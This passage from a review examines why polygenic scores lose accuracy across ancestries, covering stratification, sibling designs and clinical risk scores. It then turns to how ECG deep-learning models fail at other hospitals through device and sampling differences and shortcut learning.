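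Testing the score on new people from the same country would not reveal the problem. The score would predict height fairly well because it would identify who came from the north, so stratification would make it look more accurate than it should. An ECG model can use differences between hospitals in much the same way. Barton and colleagues suggest that this may not matter greatly for some clinical purposes, such as recommending more frequent check-ups, as long as the prediction works. But the accuracy that comes from stratification lasts only while ancestry and environment are correlated as they were in the GWAS sample. It disappears in another country, or after diets in the south improve.

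### The standard corrections

If the researchers in the example knew whether each person came from the north or the south, they could add region to the regression as a covariate. The GWAS would then compare people only within each region, and the false effect would disappear. Real samples seldom divide into labelled groups, so researchers use principal components instead, often the first 10 or 20.

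Zaidi and Mathieson (2020), in *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores*, used simulations to examine what this leaves behind. They simulated 9,000 people across a grid of 36 districts, which differed genetically about as much as British regions do, and gave them a trait with no genetic basis. The districts had always been partly separate in one version and had separated only 100 generations ago in another.

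Researchers usually compute principal components from common variants, because genotyping arrays measure these. Most common variants are older than 100 generations, so their frequencies hardly had time to diverge in the version with the recent separation. Rare variants are mostly younger and more local. The first 100 components of the common variants explained 50% of the variation along the main axis of the rare variants when the separation was ancient, but only 3% when it was recent.

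When the environment changed gradually from north to south, those 100 components removed most of the false associations under ancient separation but not under recent separation. Components computed from rare variants worked in both cases. When the environment differed in only one district, neither kind was enough, although this mainly affected rare variants.

Mixed models instead estimate how similar each pair of people is across the genome and assume that similar people have similar trait values. A variant's estimated effect is then based only on trait differences that this overall similarity doesn't explain. But researchers usually calculate the similarity from common variants too, and in the simulations mixed models failed in much the same way as principal components.

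Researchers can also restrict the GWAS to a homogeneous group. A GWAS of northerners alone would find no effect for the allele in the example. But some structure always remains within a group, and Barton and colleagues stress that no natural population is unstructured, including UK Biobank. Uneven sampling makes the remaining structure harder to correct. When Zaidi and Mathieson simulated England and Wales with the same uneven recruitment as UK Biobank, only 17 of the simulated people came from Cornwall, and scores there remained biased even after correction with rare variants.

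Restricting a GWAS to one ancestry group makes the weights more trustworthy for that group but, as with any homogeneous cohort, leaves the score untested in others. Pooling several ancestries would show whether the weights hold elsewhere, but it would bring back the differences that cause stratification.

### The case of height

Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans. From 2012, a series of papers reported that polygenic scores for height followed the same gradient. The gradient seemed too steep for genetic drift, the random change of allele frequencies over generations, so the papers concluded that natural selection had favoured height more strongly in the north. Most of the papers took their weights from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 GWAS with a total of 253,288 participants of European ancestry. Each GWAS had corrected for stratification separately,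 using its own principal components.

Two teams repeated the analysis with weights from UK Biobank, and the evidence largely disappeared. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) compared average scores in 19 European populations using a statistic that should be about 18 if genetic drift alone caused the differences. When the scores included many weakly associated variants, the statistic was 1,100 with GIANT weights, 64 with weights from white British participants in UK Biobank, and not significantly above expectation with weights from UK Biobank siblings. The GIANT and UK Biobank results were much closer for variants that had reached genome-wide significance, at 48 and 33. The ranking of populations by average score also changed with the choice of GWAS.

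*Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of weights for 1,652 variants and found that they agreed closely, with an r² of 0.78. But alleles that were more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have more positive effects on height in GIANT. This pattern accounted for only 6% of the variance in the differences between the two sets, yet it created a strong false signal because the errors were consistently in the same direction.

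Berg and colleagues also ran the British GWAS without correcting for ancestry, and the signal was still absent, so UK Biobank's main advantage was its homogeneous sample rather than better statistics. When they used a mixed-model GWAS of all of the roughly 459,000 European participants, most of whom were also in the British GWAS, a weak relationship between score and longitude appeared across Eurasia, apparently because the model did not adequately correct for the additional diversity.

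The original claim of selection had seemed safe because it also held up in a separate study of about 17,500 sibling pairs, a design that should be immune to stratification. But that study's published estimates contained a computing error that reintroduced population structure. The study's researchers released corrected estimates in 2018, which showed no consistent signal of selection.

The case also exposed a weakness in LD score regression, a common check for stratification. The check assumes that stratification affects all variants alike, while real effects produce stronger associations for variants with many correlated neighbours. This is because those variants are more likely to be correlated with a causal variant. Berg and colleagues found that allele frequencies differ more between British and Tuscan people in regions where variants have many correlated neighbours, so stratification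 can look like real genetic signal in this test.

The strongest associations with height replicate well and remain credible. Stratification mainly distorts scores that add up many weak associations, as most polygenic scores do.

### Comparing siblings

Full siblings have the same parents and therefore the same ancestry. Each child inherits one of a parent's two alleles at random, regardless of region, diet or social class. If people with more copies of an allele are taller on average than their siblings with fewer, stratification cannot be the reason.

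In *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, Howe and colleagues (2022) applied this design to about 178,000 siblings from 19 cohorts. They expressed each person's genotype as a deviation from the family average. If one sibling has two copies of an allele and the other has one, the average is 1.5 and the deviations are +0.5 and −0.5. The researchers then compared the effects estimated from these deviations with those from a standard GWAS of the same people. To avoid the winner's curse, they selected the variants in a separate part of UK Biobank.

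The estimates shrank by 10% for height (95% confidence interval 8 to 12%), 19% for smoking, 22% for cognitive ability and 47% for educational attainment (41 to 52%). Estimates for most clinical measurements, including LDL cholesterol and blood pressure, showed little evidence of change. The estimate for height did not shrink in a Chinese cohort, so the size of the bias can differ between populations.

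Stratification is only one possible cause of shrinkage. Parents' genes can influence a child through the home they provide, and siblings share that home. People also tend to choose partners like themselves. If tall people have children together, height-increasing alleles from different parts of the genome end up in the same children, so a standard GWAS estimate for each allele includes some of the effect of the others. Both processes inflate real effects by a similar factor across variants, whereas stratification most affects variants whose frequencies differ between groups. Howe and colleagues found little variation in shrinkage between variants for height and education, which suggests that stratification was not the main cause for these variants.

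*Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) used parents' genotypes, inferred from relatives where necessary, to separate the effects of a person's own alleles from everything else. Across the whole genome, the share of variance in standard GWAS effects that was unrelated to these direct effects was 10.7% for height, 10.2% for body mass index, 48.3% for educational attainment and 58.7% for depressive symptoms. The standard estimates already included a correction for principal components, and Tan and colleagues think the remaining confounding is mostly stratification.

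The two studies are compatible because Howe and colleagues examined strongly associated variants, whose real effects are large compared with the bias. Most variants have tiny effects or none, so the bias makes up more of their estimates. For body mass index, the strongest associations hardly shrink, yet a tenth of the genome-wide variance is unrelated to direct effects. Errors unrelated to direct effects would change how a score ranks people, whereas shrinking every weight by the same factor would not.

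The sibling data also supported a small part of the claim about height. Another test for selection checks whether height-increasing alleles have recently become more common in Britain. With GIANT weights, the correlation between this measure and the strength of the association with height was 0.078. In Howe and colleagues' sibling data it was 0.012, with a confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.020. There may have been some selection for height in Britain, but the evidence is far weaker than it first appeared, and such selection does not explain the difference between northern and southern Europe.

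Comparing siblings can also test a finished score. In *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy*, Kelly, Onuorah and Gilbert (2026) take pairs of siblings in which only one has a disease, count how often that sibling has the higher score, and do the same for unrelated pairs. Some loss of accuracy between siblings is normal because they share about half of their genetic variation, which makes the typical difference between their scores about 71% as large as between strangers. If a score is higher for the patient in 60% of unrelated pairs, we would expect about 57% in sibling pairs without confounding. Only a larger drop suggests that the score relies on ancestry, parental influence or partner choice.

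Sibling comparisons need very large samples because only half of the genetic variation lies within families. Researchers therefore often select variants in a standard GWAS and use siblings only to re-estimate the weights. In Zaidi and Mathieson's simulations, this reduced but did not remove the bias, because stratification had already influenced which variants entered the score. Because a sibling test is also limited to one population, it can show that a score reflects more than ancestry, but not that the score will work in people of another ancestry.

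### Why average scores cannot be compared between ancestries

A group's average score is the sum over all variants of 2pβ, where p is the allele's frequency in the group and β is its weight. Any error in β therefore distorts the difference between two groups' averages whenever p differs between them. Such errors can come from stratification or from using markers in place of causal variants, since a marker can be more common in one group even if the causal variant is not. Variants missing from the score because they were rare in the GWAS sample distort the comparison further.

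*Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding* gives the conditions that must hold for a score to estimate people's expected trait values. Genetic and environmental effects must add up without interacting, the trait must not vary with ancestry in the GWAS sample, and the people being scored must have environments similar to those of the GWAS participants. Comparisons between continents rarely come close to meeting these conditions.

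Populations may still differ genetically in a trait, but average scores are a poor way to find out. *Within-family effect of ancestry on complex traits in a Mexican population* (Wang, Berumen and colleagues, 2026) compared siblings instead. In families of mixed descent, one child inherits slightly more Indigenous American DNA than another by chance. The standard deviation of this ancestry within families was only 2 percentage points, so the study needed 17,627 families. In the general population, people with more Indigenous American ancestry were shorter, had less education and were more likely to have type 2 diabetes.

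Within families, the association between ancestry and education was close to zero, which points to social causes. The associations with height and diabetes remained. Each additional 10 percentage points of Indigenous American ancestry raised the odds of diabetes by about 67%, although the confidence interval runs from 28% to 118%. Even these effects may not be purely biological. Wang, Berumen and colleagues note that siblings with darker skin may face more discrimination, which could affect their health.

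### One cut-off for everyone

A shift in a group's average score matters when doctors apply the same cut-off to everyone. Suppose a programme offers extra screening to anyone whose score would place them in the top 5% of a reference population. If scores follow a normal distribution, the cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations above the reference mean. A second group has the same spread and the same actual risk, but its mean score is half a standard deviation higher. The cut-off is then only 1.145 standard deviations above that group's mean, and 12.6% of its members exceed it. If the group's mean were half a standard deviation below the reference mean, only 1.6% would.

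| Share of the reference population flagged | Share flagged if the mean is 0.5 higher | Share flagged if the mean is 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 0.2% |

The distortion is greater for more extreme scores, which doctors are most likely to act on. Ding and colleagues observed such shifts in 2023, when they found that scores for many traits rise or fall with genetic distance from the GWAS sample.

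Stratification can also make predicted probabilities wrong. If each standard deviation of the score multiplies the odds of disease by 1.5, an unwarranted upward shift of half a standard deviation multiplies the predicted odds by √1.5, or about 1.22. Someone with a predicted risk of 10% would actually have a risk of about 8.3%. The AUROC within each group would not change, because the shift leaves the ranking the same. Re-centring each group's scores on its own mean would remove the shift, but it would also remove any difference between the group means that reflected a real difference in risk.

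## How large is the loss for polygenic scores in practice?

Scores built in UK Biobank account for about 11% of the variance in height among other UK Biobank participants, but only about 3% in a Japanese biobank. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues, 2020) cites these figures as an example of poor transfer. But the two biobanks also differ in where their participants live and how staff collected the data, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

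A comparison within UK Biobank avoids much of this problem, since participants of every ancestry live in the United Kingdom and went through the same assessments and genotyping. Geneticists built scores for 245 traits, about half of them diseases, from 391,124 participants of UK ancestry, then tested the scores in nine ancestry groups identified mainly from principal components and country of birth. The table gives the share of variance that the scores explained in each group, relative to the share in people of UK ancestry whose data were not used to build them.

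| Ancestry group | Accuracy relative to the UK group |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 100% |
| Poland | 93.8% |
| Ashkenazi Jewish | 85.7% |
| Italy | 85.6% |
| Iran | 72.2% |
| India | 64.7% |
| China | 48.6% |
| Caribbean | 25.2% |
| Nigeria | 18.0% |

At the average rate of loss, a score that explained 40% of a trait's variance in the UK group would explain about 7% in the Nigerian group. The correlation between score and trait would fall less steeply, from 0.63 to 0.27. Accuracy declined roughly linearly with genetic distance, and some of the loss was apparent even within Europe.

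Results for some traits are far from these averages. For bilirubin, a pigment in the blood, the correlation between score and measurement was between 0.54 and 0.62 in every group except the Chinese one, where it was about 0.42. A single variant explains around 30% of the variance in bilirubin, and the most important variants are rarer in people of Chinese ancestry. For lipoprotein(a), a blood fat, a score built from a large set of variants had a correlation of about 0.75 with the measured level in the UK group, but the correlation was indistinguishable from zero in the Nigerian group.

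*Significant sparse polygenic risk scores across 813 traits in UK Biobank* reports similar losses for 569 quantitative traits. Accuracy was about 91% of the white British level in other white participants, 56% in South Asians, 47% in East Asians and 13% in people of African ancestry. For 244 yes-or-no traits, it was 80% in other white participants, close to zero in both Asian groups and slightly negative in people of African ancestry, meaning that adding the score tended to make predictions worse. Small groups contain few cases of most diseases, so these figures are probably much less reliable than those for quantitative traits. The averages in the table have a related limitation because they give more weight to traits with precise estimates.

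### Estimating accuracy for one person

A single figure for each group hides differences between its members. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, therefore estimated accuracy person by person. Their starting point is a person's genetic value, gᵢ, the score the person would have if every weight were exactly right. No GWAS can determine the weights exactly. A Bayesian method such as LDpred2 gives a range of plausible weights, and therefore a range of plausible genetic values for each person. Individual accuracy compares the uncertainty that remains after the GWAS with the uncertainty before it:

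rᵢ² = 1 − (expected variance of gᵢ after the GWAS) / (variance of gᵢ before the GWAS)

In practice, Ding and colleagues use the trait's heritability as the denominator for everyone. If the heritability is 0.5 and a person's genetic value still has a variance of 0.15 after the GWAS, the score's accuracy for that person is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

The connection with genetic distance is clearest if we assume that every variant has an effect, drawn from one normal distribution. The formula then becomes

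rᵢ² = 1 − (σₑ²/σᵦ²) × [Σⱼ (xᵢ·vⱼ)²/λⱼ] / (xᵢ·xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the person's genotype, vⱼ is the j-th principal component of the GWAS sample, and λⱼ measures how much the sample varies along that component. σₑ² is the variance of the non-genetic part of the trait, and σᵦ² is the variance of the variants' effects. A term in the sum is large when the person lies far out along a component on which the GWAS participants hardly differ, because the GWAS provided little information about the variants that set this person apart.

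Ding and colleagues built scores for 84 traits from 371,018 white British participants in UK Biobank and applied them to 36,778 people in ATLAS, a biobank in Los Angeles. The correlation between individual accuracy and genetic distance from the GWAS sample averaged −0.95. Among participants of European ancestry, the tenth of people furthest from the GWAS sample had 14% lower accuracy than the nearest tenth. The Hispanic participants nearest to the sample had about the same accuracy as those of European ancestry furthest from it, with both groups averaging 0.71 for height. About 6% of the participants belonged to none of the usual ancestry groups, and their estimated accuracy for height ranged from 0.21 to 0.63.

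Part of the −0.95 correlation follows from the definition, because the calculation assumes that each variant has the same effect in everybody, and the ratio at the end of the formula correlates almost perfectly with genetic distance in UK Biobank. The correlation was weaker for traits that depend on few variants, such as lipoprotein(a) (−0.71). To check the decline against real measurements, Ding and colleagues divided the ATLAS participants into bins by genetic distance and correlated the height score with measured height in each bin. The score's accuracy also fell with distance across the bins, with a correlation of −0.92.

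They describe their individual accuracy as an upper limit, because it doesn't account for differences in effect or for variants missing from the score. It is too high for counts of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in African Americans. A variant called Duffy-null strongly affects neutrophil counts in people of African ancestry, but the score excludes it because it is so rare in white British participants.

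The scores themselves can also shift with genetic distance. In ATLAS, neutrophil counts tended to fall as distance increased, while the scores for them tended to rise. Scores correlated with genetic distance for 82 of the 84 traits, with correlations from −0.52 to 0.74, and for 30 traits the score and the trait changed in opposite directions. Dark hair and high scores for it both became more common with distance, so some shifts may reflect real genetic differences. For years of education, the correlation with distance was −0.18 for the score but 0.03 for the trait. Population stratification or the absence of important variants from the score could produce a mismatch like this.

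### Expected uncertainty and actual error

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran GWAS of 15 traits on 336,923 white British participants in UK Biobank and tested the resulting scores on 69,500 others. For each person, they calculated the squared difference between the measured trait and its prediction, after adjusting for age, sex and other factors. Genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variance in this error for height.

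The Townsend deprivation index, a measure of how deprived a person's neighbourhood is, explained about as much of the variance in error as genetic distance did, and more for most traits. The share it explained ranged from 0.02% to 0.53% across traits. Errors increased with deprivation for 11 of the 15 traits, and the four exceptions were all white blood cell traits.

The correlation of −0.95 and the explained variance of 0.51% do not contradict each other because they measure different things. Ding and colleagues estimate how uncertain a person's genetic value should be without using the person's actual trait, and they assume that variants act alike in everyone. Wang, Lin and colleagues measure an error that also includes everything else that affects the trait, such as diet, illness, chance and any differences in genetic effects. They point out this difference themselves.

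Some arithmetic shows how both results can hold. Suppose a trait has a variance of 1, and a score explains 20% of it in people near the GWAS sample but only 4% in people far away. The average squared error is then 0.80 in the near group and 0.96 in the far group. Squared errors vary much more than this between individuals, with a standard deviation about 1.4 times their average if the errors follow a normal distribution. If the two groups are the same size, group would explain only about 0.4% of the variance in squared error, even though the score is four-fifths less accurate in the far group.

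The 0.51% for height is therefore compatible with a large loss for distant groups, and Wang, Lin and colleagues found that the height score's R² fell steadily with genetic distance when they grouped people into bins. But genetic distance cannot predict how wrong the score will be for a particular patient. Larger errors in deprived areas do not by themselves mean that the weights are worse there, because squared errors are larger wherever a trait varies more, even if the score captures genetic differences equally well.

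For white blood cell counts, the apparent loss depends heavily on the measure. The scores lost almost all their R² at a short genetic distance, but their squared errors became smaller with distance. This can happen if the counts vary less among genetically distant people, because even a useless score then makes smaller errors. For weight and body fat, squared errors were lowest at intermediate distances.

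Wang, Lin and colleagues found a stranger pattern for type 2 diabetes. They counted people as predicted cases if their score was above the 75th percentile of the GWAS sample. At medium and large genetic distances from that sample, the positive predictive value stayed roughly constant. Sensitivity, which they call recall, generally rose with distance far from the sample. The two measures followed similar trends for asthma.

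Higher sensitivity at a fixed cut-off does not necessarily mean better discrimination. A score unrelated to diabetes would flag half of the cases in a distant group where half of the people exceeded the cut-off, but only a quarter of the cases in a group where a quarter did. The positive predictive value of such a score equals the frequency of diabetes, so it would not fall if diabetes were more common in the distant group. Higher scores and more frequent diabetes in that group could therefore produce the observed pattern even if the score ranked people less well.

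### Smoking, drinking and kidney function

Most measurements of the loss concern physical traits and diseases, but Saunders, Vrieze and Liu (2026), in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, tested scores for five smoking and drinking behaviours on 217,812 participants in All of Us, a US research programme. The weights came from European-ancestry GWAS, the largest of which included 2.7 million people. Compared with their accuracy in participants of European ancestry, the scores were 3.8% as accurate in people of African ancestry, 22.5% as accurate in East Asians and 36.0% as accurate in the group that geneticists label American, whose members mostly have mixed Indigenous American and European ancestry.

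For comparison, Saunders and colleagues cite earlier figures of about 60%, 50% and 20% for physical traits and diseases. They suggest that culture and environment may make scores for behaviour transfer less well. The East Asian average covers only two of the five behaviours, because too few East Asian participants had data on the others. Even among Europeans, the scores explained between 0.32% and 11% of the variance, so some had little accuracy to lose.

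Accuracy also fell considerably within European ancestry. The score for ever having smoked regularly explained 12.7% of the variance in the tenth of European-ancestry participants nearest to the GWAS sample and 8.7% in the furthest tenth, a relative loss of 31%, compared with the 14% that Ding and colleagues estimated across their traits. Smoking also depends on circumstances that vary with ancestry within Europe, and the modelled accuracy does not account for them.

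Scores from other ancestries also tended to lose accuracy with distance from their own GWAS sample. For regular smoking, the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96 for the European score but only −0.33 for the African one. The African GWAS was about a twentieth the size of the European one, so its score was less accurate to begin with, which makes any decline harder to see.

Broad labels hide even more diversity in Africa than in Europe. In *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function*, Kamiza, Chikowore and colleagues (2026) used GWAS data from different parts of Africa and elsewhere to build scores for how well the kidneys filter blood. They tested the scores on 3,180 people in Malawi.

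| Source of the weights | R² in Malawi | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | 0.11% | 0.037 |
| Western Africa | 0.022% | 0.347 |
| Eastern Africa | 0.00028% | 0.916 |
| Many ancestries combined | 0.007% | 0.596 |

The Southern African data came from only about 4,500 people after the researchers excluded the Malawian cohort, while the multi-ancestry data came from more than a million. Kamiza and colleagues write that scores from similar populations "significantly outperformed" those from distant ones, but this may not mean that a small GWAS of genetically similar people is more useful than a much larger multi-ancestry one.

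But every R² in the table is tiny. Even the best score has a correlation of only about 0.03 with kidney function, which is too weak to be useful for any individual. The p-values test whether each score predicts anything, not whether one score is better than another, and the p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after correcting for the seven scores in the study. Kamiza and colleagues also found that variants associated with kidney function in one African region did not replicate in the others. This is consistent with differences between regions, although the regional samples were small enough to miss real associations.

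### Age, sex and deprivation within one ancestry

Accuracy can also change when ancestry stays the same. Mostafavi and colleagues divided white British participants in UK Biobank by sex, age and neighbourhood deprivation. They chose three traits for which earlier work suggested these differences might matter, so the results are not typical of all traits. For each trait, they built a score in a mixed sample, tested it on people who had not contributed to it, and repeated this 20 times.

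For diastolic blood pressure, the score's added R² was 1.15 times as high in women as in men, although the GWAS included equal numbers of both. For body mass index, it was 1.4 times as high in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest. The largest difference was for years of schooling, where the added R² was twice as high in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived. Mostafavi and colleagues note that this twofold difference is about as large as the average loss when researchers apply European scores to East Asians.

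The sex of the GWAS participants also mattered. A blood pressure score from a GWAS of women alone was 1.35 times as accurate in women as in men. A score from an equally large GWAS of men was about equally accurate in both sexes but somewhat less accurate overall.

Linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies hardly differ between these subgroups, so they cannot explain the results. Mostafavi and colleagues also found that heritability was the same or higher in subgroups where the trait varied more. A more varied environment alone would have lowered heritability in those subgroups, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

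The genetic correlations between subgroups were close to 1, yet the estimated effects were larger in the subgroups where the scores predicted better. This would fit with the same variants mattering in every subgroup but having stronger effects in some. The results for schooling are harder to interpret because education influences where people live as adults, so dividing people by deprivation also selects them partly by their schooling.

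More accurate prediction of schooling in deprived areas does not necessarily contradict the larger errors that Wang, Lin and colleagues found there. Their 15 traits were physical measurements and did not include schooling. The findings also rest on different measures of accuracy. R² and the typical error can both rise in a group if a trait varies more there and genetic differences account for a larger share of that variation.

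### Scores for breast cancer and heart disease

For scores that doctors might use, the important results are those for diseases and absolute risks. *Performance of different polygenic risk scores for breast cancer risk prediction* (Tanha, Law and colleagues, 2026) tested how well PGS313, the score in the CanRisk risk tool, predicted which women in UK Biobank would develop breast cancer within five years. *Clinical validation of an integrated risk assessment test*, a study of a breast cancer test for women in Colombia, reports results for scores that the test's developers selected separately for each ancestry group. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* also reports results for scores adapted to each group. For cardiovascular disease, *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* cites 2024 results from Topriceanu and colleagues.

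| Disease and measure | European | East Asian | South Asian | American | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, PGS313 (AUROC) | 0.64 | – | 0.58 | – | 0.57 |
| Breast cancer, selected scores (odds ratio per standard deviation) | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Atrial fibrillation (AUROC) | 0.65–0.68 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.60–0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Cardiovascular disease (AUROC) | 0.77 | – | 0.74 | – | 0.66 |

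The figures are comparable only within a row, because the rows differ in outcome and in how the researchers built their models. In every row, performance is lowest in people of African ancestry. For atrial fibrillation, a gap remains even after researchers have adapted the scores to each group.

The estimates for PGS313 in women of South Asian and African ancestry are imprecise because UK Biobank had only 43 and 27 new cases in these groups, compared with 3,083 among women of European ancestry. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.49 to 0.67 in South Asian women and from 0.46 to 0.68 in women of African ancestry. Both intervals include 0.5, which is no better than chance, and 0.64, the European result. The score could therefore work as well in these groups as in European women, or not at all.

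Tanha and colleagues also tested newer scores that use variants from across the genome. These had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69 in South Asian women, similar to their results in Europeans, and 0.59 to 0.65 in women of African ancestry. No score was best in every group.

In the data behind the Colombian test, the score developed for Europeans had the highest odds ratio in East Asian women. Its odds ratio was 1.71 per standard deviation, almost as high as in European women. The score therefore transferred well, although the confidence interval runs from 1.49 to 1.95. The estimate for American ancestry comes from only 368 women and is far less certain, with an interval from 1.17 to 1.93. In the Colombian study itself, which included 1,997 women, the odds ratio was 1.56.

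*Genetic and Nongenetic Risk Factors for Breast Cancer Risk Estimation* has a larger sample of African cases. It compared 996 women with breast cancer and 690 without it, nearly all from Nigeria. The average score was 0.268 in the women with cancer and 0.182 in the others, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 in both groups, so the averages are 0.27 standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58. An AUROC of 0.64, which PGS313 has in Europeans, requires a separation of about half a standard deviation.

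The largest recent test of polygenic scores for coronary heart disease outside the usual populations took place in Mexico City. *Polygenic prediction of coronary heart disease among 130,000 Mexican adults* (Liu, Berumen and colleagues, 2025) applied eight published scores to 133,207 people, of whom 5,163 had the disease. Their ancestry was on average 67% Indigenous American. All eight scores predicted the disease. The odds ratios per standard deviation were 1.19 to 1.29 for scores that drew on several ancestries and 1.05 to 1.22 for scores based on European data alone. The associations were broadly similar in people with more and less Indigenous American ancestry.

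Sex made a clearer difference. The best score had an odds ratio of 1.37 in men and 1.23 in women, and six of the eight scores predicted significantly better in men. Liu and colleagues mention a similar difference in Europeans, so it is not specific to Mexico. They suggest it may partly reflect definitions of heart disease developed mainly from studies of men.

Even the best score improved overall prediction very little. A model with age, sex and principal components had an AUROC of 0.716, and adding the score raised it to 0.724. When the model already included blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and other risk factors, adding the score raised the AUROC only from 0.745 to 0.749. A score can therefore remain clearly associated with disease in a new population and still add little to what a doctor already knows.

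Other researchers have reported more encouraging results for coronary disease. Ratman, Tshiaba and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic risk scores improve CAD risk prediction*, combined scores for coronary disease and type 2 diabetes with the Pooled Cohort Equations, a standard American calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk. The combined model outperformed the calculator alone in four cohorts, with significant improvements for Hispanic and South Asian people. Several of the researchers work for the genetic-testing company MyOme. The results show that adding the scores can improve a clinical tool for these groups, but not that the scores are as accurate for them as for Europeans.

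Polygenic scores can also be poorly calibrated. *Threshold-Based Overlap of Breast Cancer High-Risk Classification*, a study of 180,398 women of European and Asian background, found the scores especially useful in Asian women, but the predicted risks did not fully match the observed ones. *Precision Medicine in Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* describes a coronary score whose distribution, before adjustment for ancestry, peaked at higher values in people of African ancestry than in other groups.

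## How well do ECG models work at hospitals that did not train them?

An ECG depends partly on the machine that records it, whereas a person's genotype is the same in every laboratory. The machine samples the voltages on the skin, filters out noise and stores the result, often in the manufacturer's proprietary format. An ECG model receives the signal after these steps, which may differ at another hospital. The patients may also differ, as may the test used to determine which of them have the disease.

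### What changes between hospitals

ECG recordings differ in sampling rate, which ranges from 300 to 1,000 samples per second in research collections. A neural network receives only the sequence of numbers, not the time between them. If a heart beats 60 times a minute, consecutive beats are 500 samples apart in a recording made at 500 samples per second, but 300 apart at 300 samples per second. A network trained on the faster recordings would interpret the slower one as a heart beating 100 times a minute. Resampling the recording solves this problem, but it cannot restore detail that the machine never captured. *Enhancing ECG-based heart age*, a study of recording settings, warns that a low sampling rate loses the fastest parts of the signal and can distort its shape.

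Filters are harder to correct for. A low-pass filter removes fast fluctuations, such as those from tense muscles, but it also blunts the sharpest parts of the heartbeat. Other filters remove slow drift in the baseline. According to Karabayir and Akbilgic (2025), in *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence*, manufacturers typically keep their processing methods secret. Hospitals can also choose different settings on the same machine. *Electrocardiogram-based mortality prediction in patients with COVID-19 using machine learning* lists filter settings as a possible source of bias between Dutch hospitals. Its researchers tried to reduce the problem by normalising each hospital's recordings separately.

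Some portable devices record only one or two leads. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) tested eight models using lead I alone. On PTB-XL, a public collection of German ECGs, five of the eight had average AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.54, little better than guessing. The best reached 0.76. A model trained on a single lead can still work well for some tasks. Karabayir and Akbilgic report that a model for low ejection fraction using only lead I had an AUROC of 0.89 at its home institution and 0.90 at another.

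Hospitals also differ in whom they test. To train a model for left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD), researchers need patients who had both an ECG and an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Doctors usually order that scan because they suspect a problem, so even the patients without LVSD are often ill. Population studies instead examine people whether or not they have symptoms. At Stanford, fewer than half of the echocardiograms on record had an ECG within two weeks, and only those could enter the dataset.

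The definition of the disease can vary as well. Some studies define LVSD as an ejection fraction of 35% or less and others as 40% or less. They may measure ejection fraction by echocardiography or by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and the same echocardiogram can give different values depending on the formula. In a Russian study, the results of one common formula explained only 30% of the variance in the results of another. Errors like these make a model look less accurate even if it reads the ECG correctly.

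### How a network can learn the hospital instead of the disease

Suppose a hospital has two kinds of ECG machine. The heart failure clinic uses machine A, and most other departments use machine B, so 90% of patients with LVSD have their ECG on machine A, compared with 10% of patients without LVSD. A network that used only the type of machine to predict LVSD would have an AUROC of 0.90. It would rank 81% of case–control pairs correctly, tie on 18% and get 1% wrong.

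The network would also have an AUROC of 0.90 on other patients from the same hospital, because the hospital would use the same machines in the same way. At a second hospital with only one kind of machine, the AUROC would be 0.5. If that hospital instead used machine B in its heart failure clinic and machine A elsewhere, the AUROC would be 0.1.

Machine learning researchers call this a shortcut, and it resembles population stratification in a GWAS. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) explains that a network will take a shortcut if it can tell the manufacturers apart much more easily than it can recognise the signs of disease. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes pneumonia models that could identify the hospital and department an X-ray came from but did not generalise to other sites. Some COVID-19 models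 recognised the source of the image, because all the positive images came from one set of collections and all the negative ones from another.

A network's internal signals may reveal which machine made a recording, but this does not prove that its predictions depend on the machine. Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) devised a test for that dependence in *PhysioTRACE*. They fitted two simple classifiers to the output of large networks already trained on ECGs or brain recordings, without changing the networks. They trained one classifier on data in which device and diagnosis were correlated, and the other on the same data reweighted to make the two independent.

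They then applied both classifiers to the same test recordings twice. The first time, they weighted the recordings so that device and diagnosis went together as they had in training, and the second time they reversed the association. The extra loss of the exposed classifier measures its reliance on the device:

G = (AUROC aligned − AUROC reversed) for the exposed classifier − the same difference for the control classifier

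If the exposed classifier falls from 0.85 to 0.65 and the control falls from 0.81 to 0.80, G is 0.20 − 0.01, or 0.19. Both tests use the same patients, recordings and classifiers, so a large G cannot come from sicker patients or noisier recordings. To check the method, Mussabayeva and colleagues deliberately added a shortcut to brain recordings. When they reversed the association, the exposed classifier's score fell by 0.20 to 0.22 and the control was unaffected.

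The study's real ECGs came from PTB-XL, which records the device used for each patient. A classifier built on ECGFounder, a network trained on more than 10 million ECGs, relied on which device recorded the ECG. Removing one component of the network's output eliminated 91% of the excess loss. The study found no such reliance for another pair of devices, which had almost no association with the diagnosis. In a different network, CLEF-Small, the component that identified the device also contained information about the disease, and removing it would have lowered the AUROC by 0.039.

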